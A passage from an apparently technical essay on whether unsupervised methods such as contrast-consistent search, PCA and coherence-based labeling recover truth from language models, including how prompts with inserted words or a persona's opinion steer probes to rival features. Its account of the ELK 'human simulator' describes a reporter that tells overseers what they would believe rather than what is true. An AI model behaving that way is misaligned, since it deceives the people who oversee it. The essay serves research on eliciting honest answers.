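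A salient feature should also be learnable from few examples. Burns and colleagues trained CCS on 1, 2, 4 or more contrast pairs, drawing 32 random samples of each size, and found that it sometimes did well with only one pair. A toy calculation shows why this suggests that truth is salient. Suppose that truth accounts for 10% of the squared length of each difference, and that noise spreads the other 90% evenly over 100 directions. A probe that points along the difference of a single pair then sorts about 84% of new pairs correctly, once we know which end means "true". If truth accounts for only 1%, the probe sorts about 54% correctly.

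However, the result from single pairs is less impressive than it sounds. It varied greatly between datasets, and Burns and colleagues needed labels to choose the wording they trained on, which was the one with the highest zero-shot accuracy. Roger also found that untrained probes do surprisingly well on some easy datasets.

CCS probes also transferred between tasks. Probes trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other tasks, slightly above the 71.2% for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Training on all ten datasets gave 71.5%. Burns and colleagues suggested that models may use one representation of truth for many tasks. But they normalized each dataset separately and, for each test set, chose whichever end of the direction gave higher accuracy. A direction that pointed towards truth in one dataset and away from it in another could still have counted as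 a success.

These probes must use something besides the answer the model is about to give. Burns and colleagues tested this by putting a series of absurd answers before each question, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, and the top component's fell only from 78.8% to 76.7%. It's unclear whether the prefix made UnifiedQA imitate falsehoods, because a prefix of correct answers had similar effects.

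### What the contrast pairs contribute

Emmons concluded from the top component's results that the contrast pairs account for most of CCS's accuracy. In the current version of Burns and colleagues' results, the top component reaches 98% of the accuracy of CCS. Emmons added that a CCS probe has a constant term that the PCA classifier lacks, and that this may explain some of the remaining difference. Earlier research on word vectors used a similar method, taking the top component of ten differences such as "she" minus "he" to find a direction for gender.

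Emmons's reading supports the claim that truth is salient. If PCA finds mostly correct answers without a term for logical consistency, truth must account for much of the variation in the differences between paired activations. The reading also weakens the case for the CCS loss, since PCA does almost as well without it. Consistency still matters, but the researcher largely builds it into the data by pairing each text with a version that gives the opposite answer and subtracting one activation from the other.

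Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, found a similar tie in a harder test. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 tasks, producing 96 models that answered correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and made systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They then trained probes on easy questions with Alice's name and tested them on hard questions with Bob's. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. The top component and CCS each recovered 54% of the gap in AUROC between an untruthful baseline and a truthful one, compared with 75% for the best labeled probe.

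When the unlabeled training examples included both names and both difficulty levels, the top component recovered 36% of the gap and CCS recovered 15%. The consistency loss gave no extra protection in this test, even though the unsupervised probes were now trained on the kind of question they were tested on.

### Truth or a matching label?

Some of Burns and colleagues' datasets cover only the sentiment or topic of a text, so a probe might not be detecting truth there. For a film review, the answer is true exactly when the last word suits the tone of the text, and a model could represent that match without representing truth in general. Sentiment alone can't explain the results, because it is the same in both halves of a pair and cancels out.

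The transfer results answer part of this objection. Knowing whether a word suits the tone of a review helps little in choosing how to do a household task, so a probe that transfers from Amazon reviews to such tasks presumably detects something broader. That might still be plausibility rather than truth, since several of the ten tasks involve choosing the most natural ending, cause or procedure.

Marks and Tegmark provided better evidence with short factual statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words. They trained probes on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their counterparts with "smaller". In Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, these probes classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary correctly, whether they were trained with CCS or with labels. Number comparisons and Spanish translations share neither a topic nor a pair of answer words, so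 a topic label can't explain this accuracy.

To rule out plausibility as well, Marks and Tegmark used negated statements, in which truth and probability conflict. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B rates "France" as the most probable country, although it makes the sentence false. Truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63 across the negated city statements and −0.89 across the negated Spanish translations. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability were negatively correlated. Probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements about cities generalized better to the negated translations than probes trained only on affirmative statements.

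Marks and Tegmark also changed the activations to see whether the models use these directions. In Llama-2-70B, subtracting the CCS direction learned from the comparisons made the model label true translations false about as confidently as it did false ones. Adding it to false translations moved the model's labels 57% of the way towards those for true ones. In Llama-2-13B, the two effects were only 17% and 8%, although the probes were about as accurate. For such simple statements, the larger model has a direction that affects its judgments of truth and doesn't just track topic or plausibility. Marks and Tegmark acknowledged that they couldn't distinguish truth from "commonly believed", because their statements were uncontroversial.

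### Why a linear truth direction forms

Marks and Tegmark found that the prominent directions became more abstract as models grew. In Llama-2-7B, comparisons of numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In Llama-2-13B, true and false statements separated, but the direction for "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than". In Llama-2-70B, true and false statements of both kinds separated along the same direction. True and false statements often separated clearly in the top two principal components, but Marks and Tegmark had chosen statements that varied little in other ways, which made truth easier to see.

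Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, tested the idea that truth is useful for prediction. They first checked whether false statements cluster, using 2,913 news articles with a factuality label for each event. About 2.1% of the events were certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance.

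They then trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. In a share $\rho$ of the sequences, both attributes were correct, as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In the rest, both were random. A model that works out from the first attribute which kind of sequence it is reading can predict the second one better. With many possible attributes, the average benefit in bits is

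$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho).$$

The entropy of the true/false label is 1 bit when half of the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. The models still learned to separate true from false sequences along a line when 99% were true. They memorized the correct attributes within about 1,000 training batches, and the truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500.

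The networks did this by comparing the attribute they recalled with the one in the statement. When the two match, their contributions partly cancel, so the activation vector is shorter. The network then rescales every vector to the same length, which turns the difference in length into a difference along a direction. Suppose every activation has a constant part of length 1, and a mismatch adds a perpendicular part of length $\sqrt3$. The activation then has length 1 for a true statement and 2 for a false one. After rescaling to length 1, the constant part is 1 for the true statement and 0.5 for the false one, so a linear probe can tell them apart.

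Larger models show some of the same behavior. Ravfogel and colleagues found that in Llama-3-8B, the correct completion was less than a quarter as likely after two false statements as after two true ones. They also tracked Pythia-6.9B during training. After 1,000 steps, it completed almost no facts correctly, and a probe for the truth of the context had an AUROC of 0.47, no better than guessing. After 10,000 steps, the model completed 55% of the facts correctly and the probe reached 0.67. By the end of training, the model completed 88% correctly and the probe reached 0.83. The truth signal developed more gradually than in the small networks, and they found no evidence that rescaling produced it. They presented their mechanism as one of several possible routes.

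This work gives a good reason to expect a truth direction, but it doesn't show that the direction will have high variance. In the small networks, "true" meant the attribute that most often followed a subject in the training data, so a widespread misconception would count as true.

The truth direction is also more prominent in some layers than in others. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi used labeled data to train probes on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the probes almost perfectly separated true from false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." But in layers 4 to 10, the same probes tended to rank false statements containing "not" above true ones, giving an AUROC near 0. At layer 7, a direction whose meaning flips under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, while a general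 direction that works for both kinds of statement explained about 10%. The two explained similar shares at layer 12, and the general direction explained more in the middle layers. For arithmetic and for counting cities in a list, truth became linearly readable only in later layers. A search for the most prominent feature could therefore find general truth in one layer and a mixture of truth and grammar in another.

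More training doesn't reliably make a model favor truth over what merely sounds true. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of the open model OLMo3 saved during its training. Their prompts gave labeled examples of obviously true and false claims, then asked about surprising truths and common misconceptions, such as whether a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. The versions switched back and forth between judging by what is true and by what sounds true, while their scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Wen and colleagues suggested that circuits for general concepts compete with shallower ones for a network's limited capacity, and that recent training data may determine which prevail. The study used prompts rather than probes, so it leaves open whether the variance along a truth direction rises and falls in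 the same way.

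## The case that truth is the simplest consistent answer

How much a model's activations vary along the truth direction depends on the layer and the dataset. A preference for simplicity might be more reliable across both. The argument is that a model that already represents the facts needs little extra computation to report them, while most other consistent sets of answers would need more.

### Simple relative to what?

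Counting parameters can't show which of two linear probes on the same model is simpler. On GPT-J, a truth probe and an Alice probe each have 4,096 weights and one constant. At eight bits per weight, either takes about 33,000 bits to write down, far more than the 600 bits needed to list arbitrary answers to 600 questions.

Weight size differs between directions, but it mostly measures variance again, since a feature with three times the scale needs a third of the weight to have the same effect. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared CCS with an unsupervised probe that favors labels predictable from one another, and found the two about equally accurate. They attributed this to both methods maximizing the margin between the two groups of answers.

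Simplicity differs from salience when we measure it relative to what the model already computes. Rescaling the activations changes the variance along the truth direction but doesn't change how much computation someone must add to the model to get true answers out of it.

### The translator and the simulator

The best-known version of this argument, along with reasons to doubt it, comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. The system's core is a predictor, a network that takes camera footage and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. If a thief is going to tamper with the camera, the predictor must represent the tampering to predict the misleading footage. The developers therefore add a reporter, a component trained to answer questions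 such as "Is the diamond in the room?" from the predictor's internal state. People label the reporter's training examples, which cover only situations they understand.

Two reporters fit those labels equally well. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human concepts and reads off where the diamond is. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage. Their answers differ only when the footage would fool a person, which never happens in training, so they have the same training loss. This is the same tie as the one between truth and Alice's opinion, with a human observer in Alice's place. Labels can't break the tie because people supply them. If the labels contain mistakes, the simulator fits them better because it reproduces the mistakes.

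The translator looks simpler because it only needs to locate each human concept in the predictor, while the simulator needs a complete model of how people picture the world and draw conclusions from what they see. Restricting the reporter to questions about diamonds should widen the gap, since the translator then needs only a few concepts and the simulator still needs most of its model of people. If the shortest description of the simulator has length $H$, and that of the translator has length $T(n)$ when the predictor has size $n$, then a penalty on complexity selects the translator whenever $T(n) < H$.

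Christiano and colleagues objected that $T(n)$ may grow with the predictor, while $H$ stays fixed. If a predictor represents the room as a set of solid objects, translation is easy. If it represents molecules, atoms or fields, the translator needs further steps to reach "diamond" and eventually becomes longer than the simulator. They conceded that this example is unrealistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity, but noted that the inner workings of existing networks already look complicated enough to make translation hard.

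A further difficulty is that language models learn from human writing, so they already contain much of what a simulator needs, and more capable models presumably contain more. $H$ may therefore be small too, given what such a model already computes. Christiano and colleagues warned that letting the reporter share parameters with the predictor could create a bias towards imitating people.

### Penalties on computing time and inconsistency

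A penalty on computing time might favor the translator even when its description is longer. The translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed about what happened, while the simulator has to start again from the footage for every question.

This fails if the reasoning needed in training is easy. Suppose simulating a person takes a billion steps, however large the predictor is. If the predictor has $10^{13}$ internal variables and the translator must examine 1% of them, translation takes at least 100 billion steps. Harder training questions would help only if the predictor can solve them and the simulator can't solve them with little computation. Questions about an encrypted message wouldn't help, for example, because neither could decrypt it. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a clever choice of questions would give the translator a lasting advantage, and they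 found this proposal more hopeful than the ones before it.

They also considered penalizing reporters for using results that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the footage last, so a reporter that depends on it is suspicious. But what a person will believe can be settled before the truth is. For example, a thief might disable the camera undetectably and then decide whether to take the diamond. Before the thief decides, it is already certain that a person will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter penalized for using later results will therefore answer "safe" whether or not the thief takes the diamond.

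Another proposal, the closest to CCS, compares a reporter's answers across many situations. A simulator might report tampering in one situation and deny it in a nearly identical one where the evidence is out of view. However, training could produce a reporter whose answers pass every check people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspected that such a reporter always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved this suspicion right for the CCS loss. It is less clear whether a deceptive but consistent reporter would take little computation, and Christiano and colleagues called their argument on this point far from watertight.

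Later proposals had similar problems. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state. A reporter can earn this reward by using that state as a random seed to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the footage. If the simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator, this reporter is too.

All these counterexamples come from a worst-case method, in which one conceivable failure is enough to reject a proposal. They show that no penalty on this list guarantees a translator, but not how often training would produce a simulator.

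### Labels that predict one another

A pretrained language model offers a practical way to measure simplicity relative to what it has learned: one can check how well it predicts a whole set of answers. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, searches for labels that the model can predict from one another. It uses the model's output probabilities, not its activations. For a dataset $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

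$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) \;-\; \sum_{i,j} c(x_i, y_i, x_j, y_j).$$

The first sum is called mutual predictability. $P_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to an example's label when shown all the other examples with their labels. The second sum counts contradictions, with $c = 1$ if two labels can't both be right and 0 otherwise. The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two sums.

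Wen and colleagues illustrated the score with two pairs of opposing claims. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether hacking unit tests or writing correct code is more harmless. There are sixteen ways to label the four claims true or false. Requiring exactly one claim in each pair to be true leaves four. Two of these follow the usual meaning of "harmless" in one pair and reverse it in the other, so their labels don't predict each other well. Of the other two, one follows the usual meaning in both pairs and one reverses it in both, and the model assigns the first a higher probability. ICM can therefore determine which end of a concept means "true", which the CCS loss can't do.

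Checking every possible labeling is infeasible, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. It picks another example, or one it has already labeled, and assigns the label that the model finds most likely given the rest.
3. It looks for contradictions and resolves each in the way that gives the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by an amount $d$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ starts at 10 and slowly declines.

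Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape poor starting labels. With the published settings, it accepts a change that lowers the score by 1 about 90% of the time at the start and about 43% by step 2,000. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on one task dropped only moderately.

The main tests used Llama 3.1, a family of open models from 2024. The tasks were to recognize common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), check solutions to school math problems (GSM8K), choose the better of two chatbot responses (Alpaca) and guess which of two blog posts a man wrote. The table gives the percent accuracy after fine-tuning on each set of labels. The CCS column instead gives the accuracy of the best probe from any layer. The reference labels are the correct answers, except on Alpaca, where they are the judgments of individual human annotators.

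| Task | CCS | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 78.1 |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 65.5 |
| Author's gender | not tested | 79.7 | 77.0 | 80.5 |

People guessed the author's gender correctly only 60% of the time, so ICM drew out an ability that training on human labels would have hidden. Wen and colleagues also used a variant of ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on math and code.

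Mutual predictability matters more than the logical rules in these results. Removing the rules lowered accuracy only moderately on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search almost always gave every example the same label without them. ICM's labels also worked better as prompt examples than correct labels randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. Wen and colleagues suspected that ICM's labels fit the model's understanding of the task better. If so, ICM's mistakes follow a pattern, and there is no reason to expect a search for coherent labels to correct them.

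Wen and colleagues designed one task to make ICM fail. They generated pairs of poems in which only one poem mentions the sun, defined that poem as the better one, and told the model only to judge which poem is better. ICM did no better than chance, and they concluded that it can't elicit a concept that isn't salient to the model. They use "salient" to mean how readily the concept comes up in the model's predictions, not variance in the activations. The rule "choose the poem that mentions the sun" is much shorter than any account of what makes a poem good, so ICM evidently doesn't select for short descriptions in English.

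### Coherence as a short description

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offered a theory of why methods like ICM work. They define the coherence of a set of answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ as

$$\chi = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, \text{the answers before } y_i\big).$$

If the order of the questions doesn't matter, this is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set of answers. By a standard result in information theory, an answer set with probability $p$ can be encoded in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. The most coherent answer set is therefore the one with the shortest description in a code based on the model's probabilities.

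In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Everyone else chooses mustard or something else for burgers and, independently, ketchup or something else for fries, with equal chances. Mayonnaise is the least popular choice for each food, at 30% against 35% for each alternative. But mayonnaise on both has a probability of 0.3 and takes 1.74 bits, while mustard with ketchup has a probability of 0.175 and takes 2.51 bits. Favoring coherence can therefore mean rejecting the most likely answer to each separate question, which is how it might correct a model's individual mistakes.

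The same arithmetic suggests a different reading of the poem experiment. Suppose the rule that sun poems are better takes 20 bits to state, which corresponds to a probability of about one in a million, but lets the model predict each label with 99% confidence. The ordinary idea of a good poem takes only 1 bit, but because taste is uncertain, the model predicts each label with 80% confidence. For 20 pairs of poems, the sun labels take 20.3 bits in total and the ordinary ones 7.4. For 100 pairs, the sun labels take 21.5 bits and the ordinary ones 33.2. With enough data, the sun rule has the shorter description, even though it is trivial. ICM's score favors it even more, since predicting each label from all the others leaves out the bits needed to introduce the rule. If these numbers are at all realistic, ICM missed the sun rule because its search began with random labels that gave no hint of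 it. A sharply defined rival could beat a vaguer truth in the same way if the search happened to find that rival.

Qiu and colleagues proved an accuracy guarantee for a learner that has some correct labels and trades its accuracy on them against the coherence of all its answers. If the true answers take $B$ bits under the model and the learner has $N$ correct labels, then with probability $1-\delta$ its accuracy is at least

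$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{4B + 2\log_2 e + 2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

For $B = 100$ and 95% confidence, 10,000 labels guarantee an accuracy of about 80%, while 1,000 labels guarantee only 36%, which is useless for yes-no questions. Another theorem shows that, for very high confidence levels, a bound of this kind is best when the model is as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers. This is why they use a pretrained model. They acknowledged that a method with a better lower bound isn't necessarily the most accurate, and that they hadn't compared coherence with other forms of regularization.

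ICM has no correct labels, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it directly. Qiu and colleagues conjectured that the pretraining data take the place of the labels, and gave a heuristic argument for this. The guarantee also assumes that the true answers have a shorter description than the average answer set drawn from the model. They warned that if this assumption fails, the search may settle on answers that are coherent but false.

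That condition only requires the true answers to take fewer bits than the average set, but finding them without labels requires them to take fewer than every other set. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to a set of popular misconceptions, 0.3 to the true answers and 0.01 to each of twenty other sets. The true answers take 1.74 bits, below the probability-weighted average of 2.35, so the condition holds. But the misconceptions take only 1 bit, so maximizing coherence returns them instead.

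The experiments by Qiu and colleagues gave mixed evidence. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave higher probabilities to deliberately deceptive math solutions by GPT-5 than to honest ones when it read each solution alone. The honest solutions scored higher when the researchers measured how much related solutions helped predict one another. In another test, they repeatedly resampled a 1-billion-parameter model's answers to math problems, each time showing it some of its other answers. Accuracy rose from 25% to a peak that averaged 46%, then fell to 36% by the end of the run, and stopping at the peak would require labels.

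They also resampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to twelve scientific and four emotional questions for 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". They had picked the setup where this effect was clearest, and the effect concerns style, not accuracy. Still, the most coherent set of answers used a single voice, and the objective doesn't require that voice to be truthful.

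### Is a consistent falsehood harder to learn?

If truth owes its advantage to simplicity, a model should learn it more easily than a falsehood that follows no rule, but not much more easily than one that follows a simple rule. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small transformers on 5,000 math problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He added up the probability a model gives to the correct solution and all possible wrong ones, and measured the correct solution's share of that total. A model that merely reproduces the training frequencies scores 50%.

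When the errors were random, the share was 59.0% in the largest model, which had 86 million parameters. The share was below 50% in smaller models, partly because they spread probability over wrong solutions that never appeared in training. The largest model had no preference for truth over falsehood when all the errors followed one false rule for each type of problem. Its share was then 48.8%, or 49.3% on problems whose correct and false solutions had the same length.

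This fits the simplicity account, but the results of a more direct test do not. Krestnikov made a false multiplication rule more complex by having it store 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. If simplicity drove the preference, the correct share should have risen as the false rule got longer. At 86 million parameters, the share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively. He therefore no longer presents compression as a measured mechanism. The 55.6% is an exception to the main result, because it shows some preference for truth over a single simple false rule. These models are tiny and saw truth and error equally often, so the results are weak evidence of how strongly ordinary text favors truth. They suggest that training alone won't filter out a falsehood just because it is false.

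### What random labels can do

ICM's benchmark results would be strong evidence for coherence if nothing simpler could match them. Shrivastava and colleagues tested several simpler methods on the same tasks. They measured how much each method closed the performance gap between a model with no examples in its prompt and the same model with many correctly labeled examples. A prompt with randomly labeled examples closed 53–93% of the gap.

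Random labels contain no information about which answers are true, and they don't form a coherent set, so the improvement must come from seeing what the questions look like and which words serve as answers. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of correctly labeled examples. Part of the original gap may also come from a stray space at the end of the prompts that Wen and colleagues used, after which Llama models tend to predict numbers instead of words such as "True".

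Task format explains only part of the gain. On GSM8K, randomly labeled examples raised accuracy by about 10 points to 61%, while correctly labeled ones reached 68%. To close the rest of the gap, Shrivastava and colleagues used the model's predictions from one round as the examples for the next and changed any that contradicted each other. This closed 83–100% of the gap across the tasks. In later tests published by Anthropic, reusing predictions in this way also often gave labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute. Repeated prediction can make labels more coherent even when coherence isn't the objective, so coherence may explain some of the remaining gain.

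The logical rules may have helped more than they should on TruthfulQA, where two answers to a question counted as consistent if they had the same label and the answer key marked both true or both false. One obviously false answer could therefore reveal the correct labels for several others. Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code. On Alpaca, its label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labeled all 256 examples.

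On these benchmarks, truth is selected largely because of how the task is worded. A prompt that ends with "I think this Claim is" already calls for a judgment of truth, and random examples make the task clearer. These results are compatible with truth having a short description under the model, but they can't show that truth would be selected over an equally coherent rival. Shrivastava and colleagues noted that their datasets contained no common feature more salient than truth, and that the same methods did significantly worse in more realistic tests. They saw no strong reason to expect such techniques to work where people's beliefs are consistent, salient and wrong.

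## The case that the prompts decide what is salient

In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues added rival features to the prompts, and their unsupervised probes often found those features instead of truth. They concluded that these methods detect whichever feature is most prominent in the activations, and that researchers have no principled way of choosing prompts that make truth the most prominent.

The strongest version of this argument starts from the fact that salience depends on the texts as well as on the model. The model determines how far apart two kinds of text lie along a direction, but whoever writes the prompts determines how often each kind occurs. Suppose that Alice calls a share $q$ of the reviews positive, regardless of their actual sentiment. If her feature has scale $b$, its variance after normalization is

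$$4q(1-q)\,b^2.$$

Let $b$ be three times the scale of truth, and let half of the reviews be positive. If Alice also calls half of them positive, her feature has nine times the variance of truth. If she calls more than about 97% of them positive, truth has the greater variance. Prompts can also change the scale itself, for example by making her opinion more emphatic.

Anyone who can edit the prompts can therefore change which feature an unsupervised probe finds, without changing what the model knows. The CCS loss doesn't prevent this, since the two theorems show that it fits any way of sorting the questions. This can also happen by accident. In a forum post about the study, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues gave the example of a dataset whose questions all begin with either "What" or "Why". A researcher might never notice such a pattern.

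Farquhar and colleagues tested three models: Chinchilla-70B, a 2022 model trained only to predict text; T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had also used; and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained further to follow instructions (instruction tuning). They compared default prompts with modified ones, using CCS, PCA and k-means, a standard method that sorts the differences between halves into two clusters. A probe trained with correct labels worked well throughout, so the models still represented the right answers when the unsupervised methods missed them.

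### Two random words

The first experiment used film reviews. The default prompt ended with the claim that the sentiment was "positive" or "negative". The modified prompts added a word at the end, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. Both prompts in a contrast pair got the same word.

The unsupervised methods classified sentiment well on Chinchilla with the default prompts, but their accuracy fell to about 50% with the extra words. PCA and k-means instead separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews, and a substantial number of the 50 CCS runs did so perfectly.

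Many of the other runs found neither the sentiment nor the inserted word. Vikrant Varma, a co-author, told Filan (2024) in an interview that the team had struggled to work out what such probes detect. He also thought the lower-loss runs were the ones that had found the inserted words. If so, keeping the lowest-loss run, as Burns and colleagues did, would have selected a probe for "Banana". The two-feature model of training predicts the same result when the rival has the larger scale.

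The inserted words were not always the most salient feature. When the task was to identify the topic of a passage, truth remained the top principal component in Chinchilla and the inserted word came second. PCA and k-means mostly gave correct answers on this task, while some CCS runs found truth and others found the inserted word. The inserted words also had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, although some CCS runs still found them. The same two words can therefore be more salient than truth on one dataset but not on another, which fits the view that salience depends on both the model and the data.

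### Why the inserted word does not cancel

Sam Marks raised a puzzle in the comments on the forum post. The extra word is the same in both halves of a pair, so it should cancel out. A probe for "Banana" would have a high loss, like the probe for mentions of an actor.

Rohin Shah, another co-author, replied that the probe detects an "exclusive or" of the inserted word and the answer word. An exclusive or is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. If we write each condition as +1 or −1, the exclusive or is their product, apart from the choice of sign. The table shows each feature's value before and after normalization.

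| Text ends in | Answer word | Inserted word | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "positive. Banana" | +1 → 0 | +1 → +1 | +1 → +1 |
| "negative. Banana" | −1 → 0 | +1 → +1 | −1 → −1 |
| "positive. Shed" | +1 → 0 | −1 → −1 | −1 → −1 |
| "negative. Shed" | −1 → 0 | −1 → −1 | +1 → +1 |

Normalization removes the answer word but leaves the product unchanged, because the product averages zero among the "positive" texts and among the "negative" ones. Subtracting the "negative" half of each pair from the "positive" half then cancels the inserted word, but the product leaves +2 for every "Banana" review and −2 for every "Shed" review. A probe along this direction gives the two halves opposite scores, as CCS requires, and its averaged answer to each question shows which word the researchers inserted.

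This only works if the model gives the product a direction of its own. Let $\phi_{PB}$ be the average activation for texts ending in "positive. Banana", and name the other three averages in the same way. The direction of the product is

$$r = \tfrac14\left[(\phi_{PB} - \phi_{NB}) - (\phi_{PS} - \phi_{NS})\right].$$

If changing "positive" to "negative" has the same effect on the activation before "Banana" as before "Shed", then $r$ is zero and the puzzle remains. If the effects differ consistently, a linear probe can use the difference. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) applies the same kind of double difference to truth and negation in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

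Marks thought it very unlikely that models would represent such products without a use for them. He ran experiments to disprove Shah's claim, but reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* that they confirmed it. He put "Alice:" or "Bob:" before statements about cities, half of which contained the word "not". In Llama-2-13B, a linear probe could detect the combination of the name and "not" almost perfectly. He then subtracted the average separately for negated and unnegated statements, as CCS normalization does for the two answer words. Probes could no longer detect "not", but they could still detect the combination.

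A probe can reach 75% on such a test even if the model has no direction for the combination, by detecting whether at least one of the two conditions holds. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, accuracy did not exceed 75%, so the combination probably depends on something the model learned in training. The result may not be universal, since one commenter who tried a name combined with the sentiment of product reviews in a different model got no higher than 75%.

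Varma found the result less mysterious when described as entanglement, in which a model that reads "Banana" after "negative" starts a computation involving both words. A commenter on Marks's post suggested this could happen because the parts of the network that carry information between words have limited capacity, so a model may record one feature slightly differently when it is also recording the other.

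A direction can exist without being prominent. In Marks's data, "not" and the name appeared among the top three principal components, while their combination only began to appear from the sixth. But contrast pairs remove most of the competing features. After normalization and subtraction, only combinations with the answer word remain, and one that was faint in the original data can be the largest of them. The subtraction that makes truth stand out therefore also makes other combinations with the answer word stand out.

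The position of the inserted words probably helped as well, because the activations came from the last word of each text, which in this experiment was "Banana" or "Shed".

More of the usual normalization wouldn't solve the problem, because truth is also a combination with the answer word. In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito and colleagues proposed a more selective version. They averaged the two halves of each pair, grouped pairs with similar averages, and normalized each group separately. In a group where every text ends in "Banana", the inserted word is always +1, so the product equals the answer word and normalization removes it. On Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, this raised the accuracy of CCS on reviews with random words from 53% to 77%, and the accuracy of the top component from 51% to 81%. A probe trained with labels reached 94%.

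Laurito and colleagues acknowledged that the method assumes the averages contain no information about knowledge. This is risky for film reviews, because both halves of a pair contain the same review, so its sentiment survives the averaging. If the groups formed around sentiment instead of the inserted word, truth within each group would depend only on the answer word, and normalization would delete it. In this simplified picture, the method helps when the inserted word is more prominent in the averages than the sentiment, which again depends on the prompts.

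### An opinion stated outright

The second experiment inserted an opinion, which is less artificial than a random word. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. It then gave the review, her randomly chosen opinion of it, and the words "What do you think? I think it is" followed by an answer. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. The CCS runs no longer split between two features, and the problem appeared in every layer that Farquhar and colleagues examined.

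One mention of Alice's opinion was enough to make the probes on Chinchilla and T5-11B follow it. The instruction-tuned T5-FLAN-XXL needed more emphasis, with added sentences such as "She says it's clearly positive." Farquhar and colleagues varied the number of statements from zero to seven and found that this model's probes eventually followed Alice's opinion too. This is the most direct evidence for their view, because the model, the reviews and Alice's opinions stayed the same, and repetition alone determined which feature the probes found.

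The effect was weaker in the replication by Laurito and colleagues. On Mistral-7B, Alice's opinion lowered the accuracy of CCS to 56%, but only a few runs produced probes that tracked her opinion. The opinion evidently disrupted the search but usually didn't determine which probe it found. On the other five models, all with fewer than ten billion parameters, probes often did track her opinion, though less than in the original study.

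Varma also pointed out that the prompt encourages the model to answer as Alice would, so the probe may have found the word the model was about to predict rather than a representation of her opinion. The replication gives some evidence against this, because inserting the opinion hardly changed most of the models' own answers. Phi-3, for example, classified 93% of the reviews correctly without it and 92% with it. But Gemma-7B and Pythia-6.9B answered at chance either way, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

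### An opinion the prompt only implies

In the third experiment, Alice never stated a view on the question being asked. The task was to choose the topic of a short passage from two options, and the prompt began with three examples of Alice's answers. In the default version, she answered all three correctly. In the modified version, she got the two examples about companies wrong, with the explanation that she is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "company". This introduction was the same for every question.

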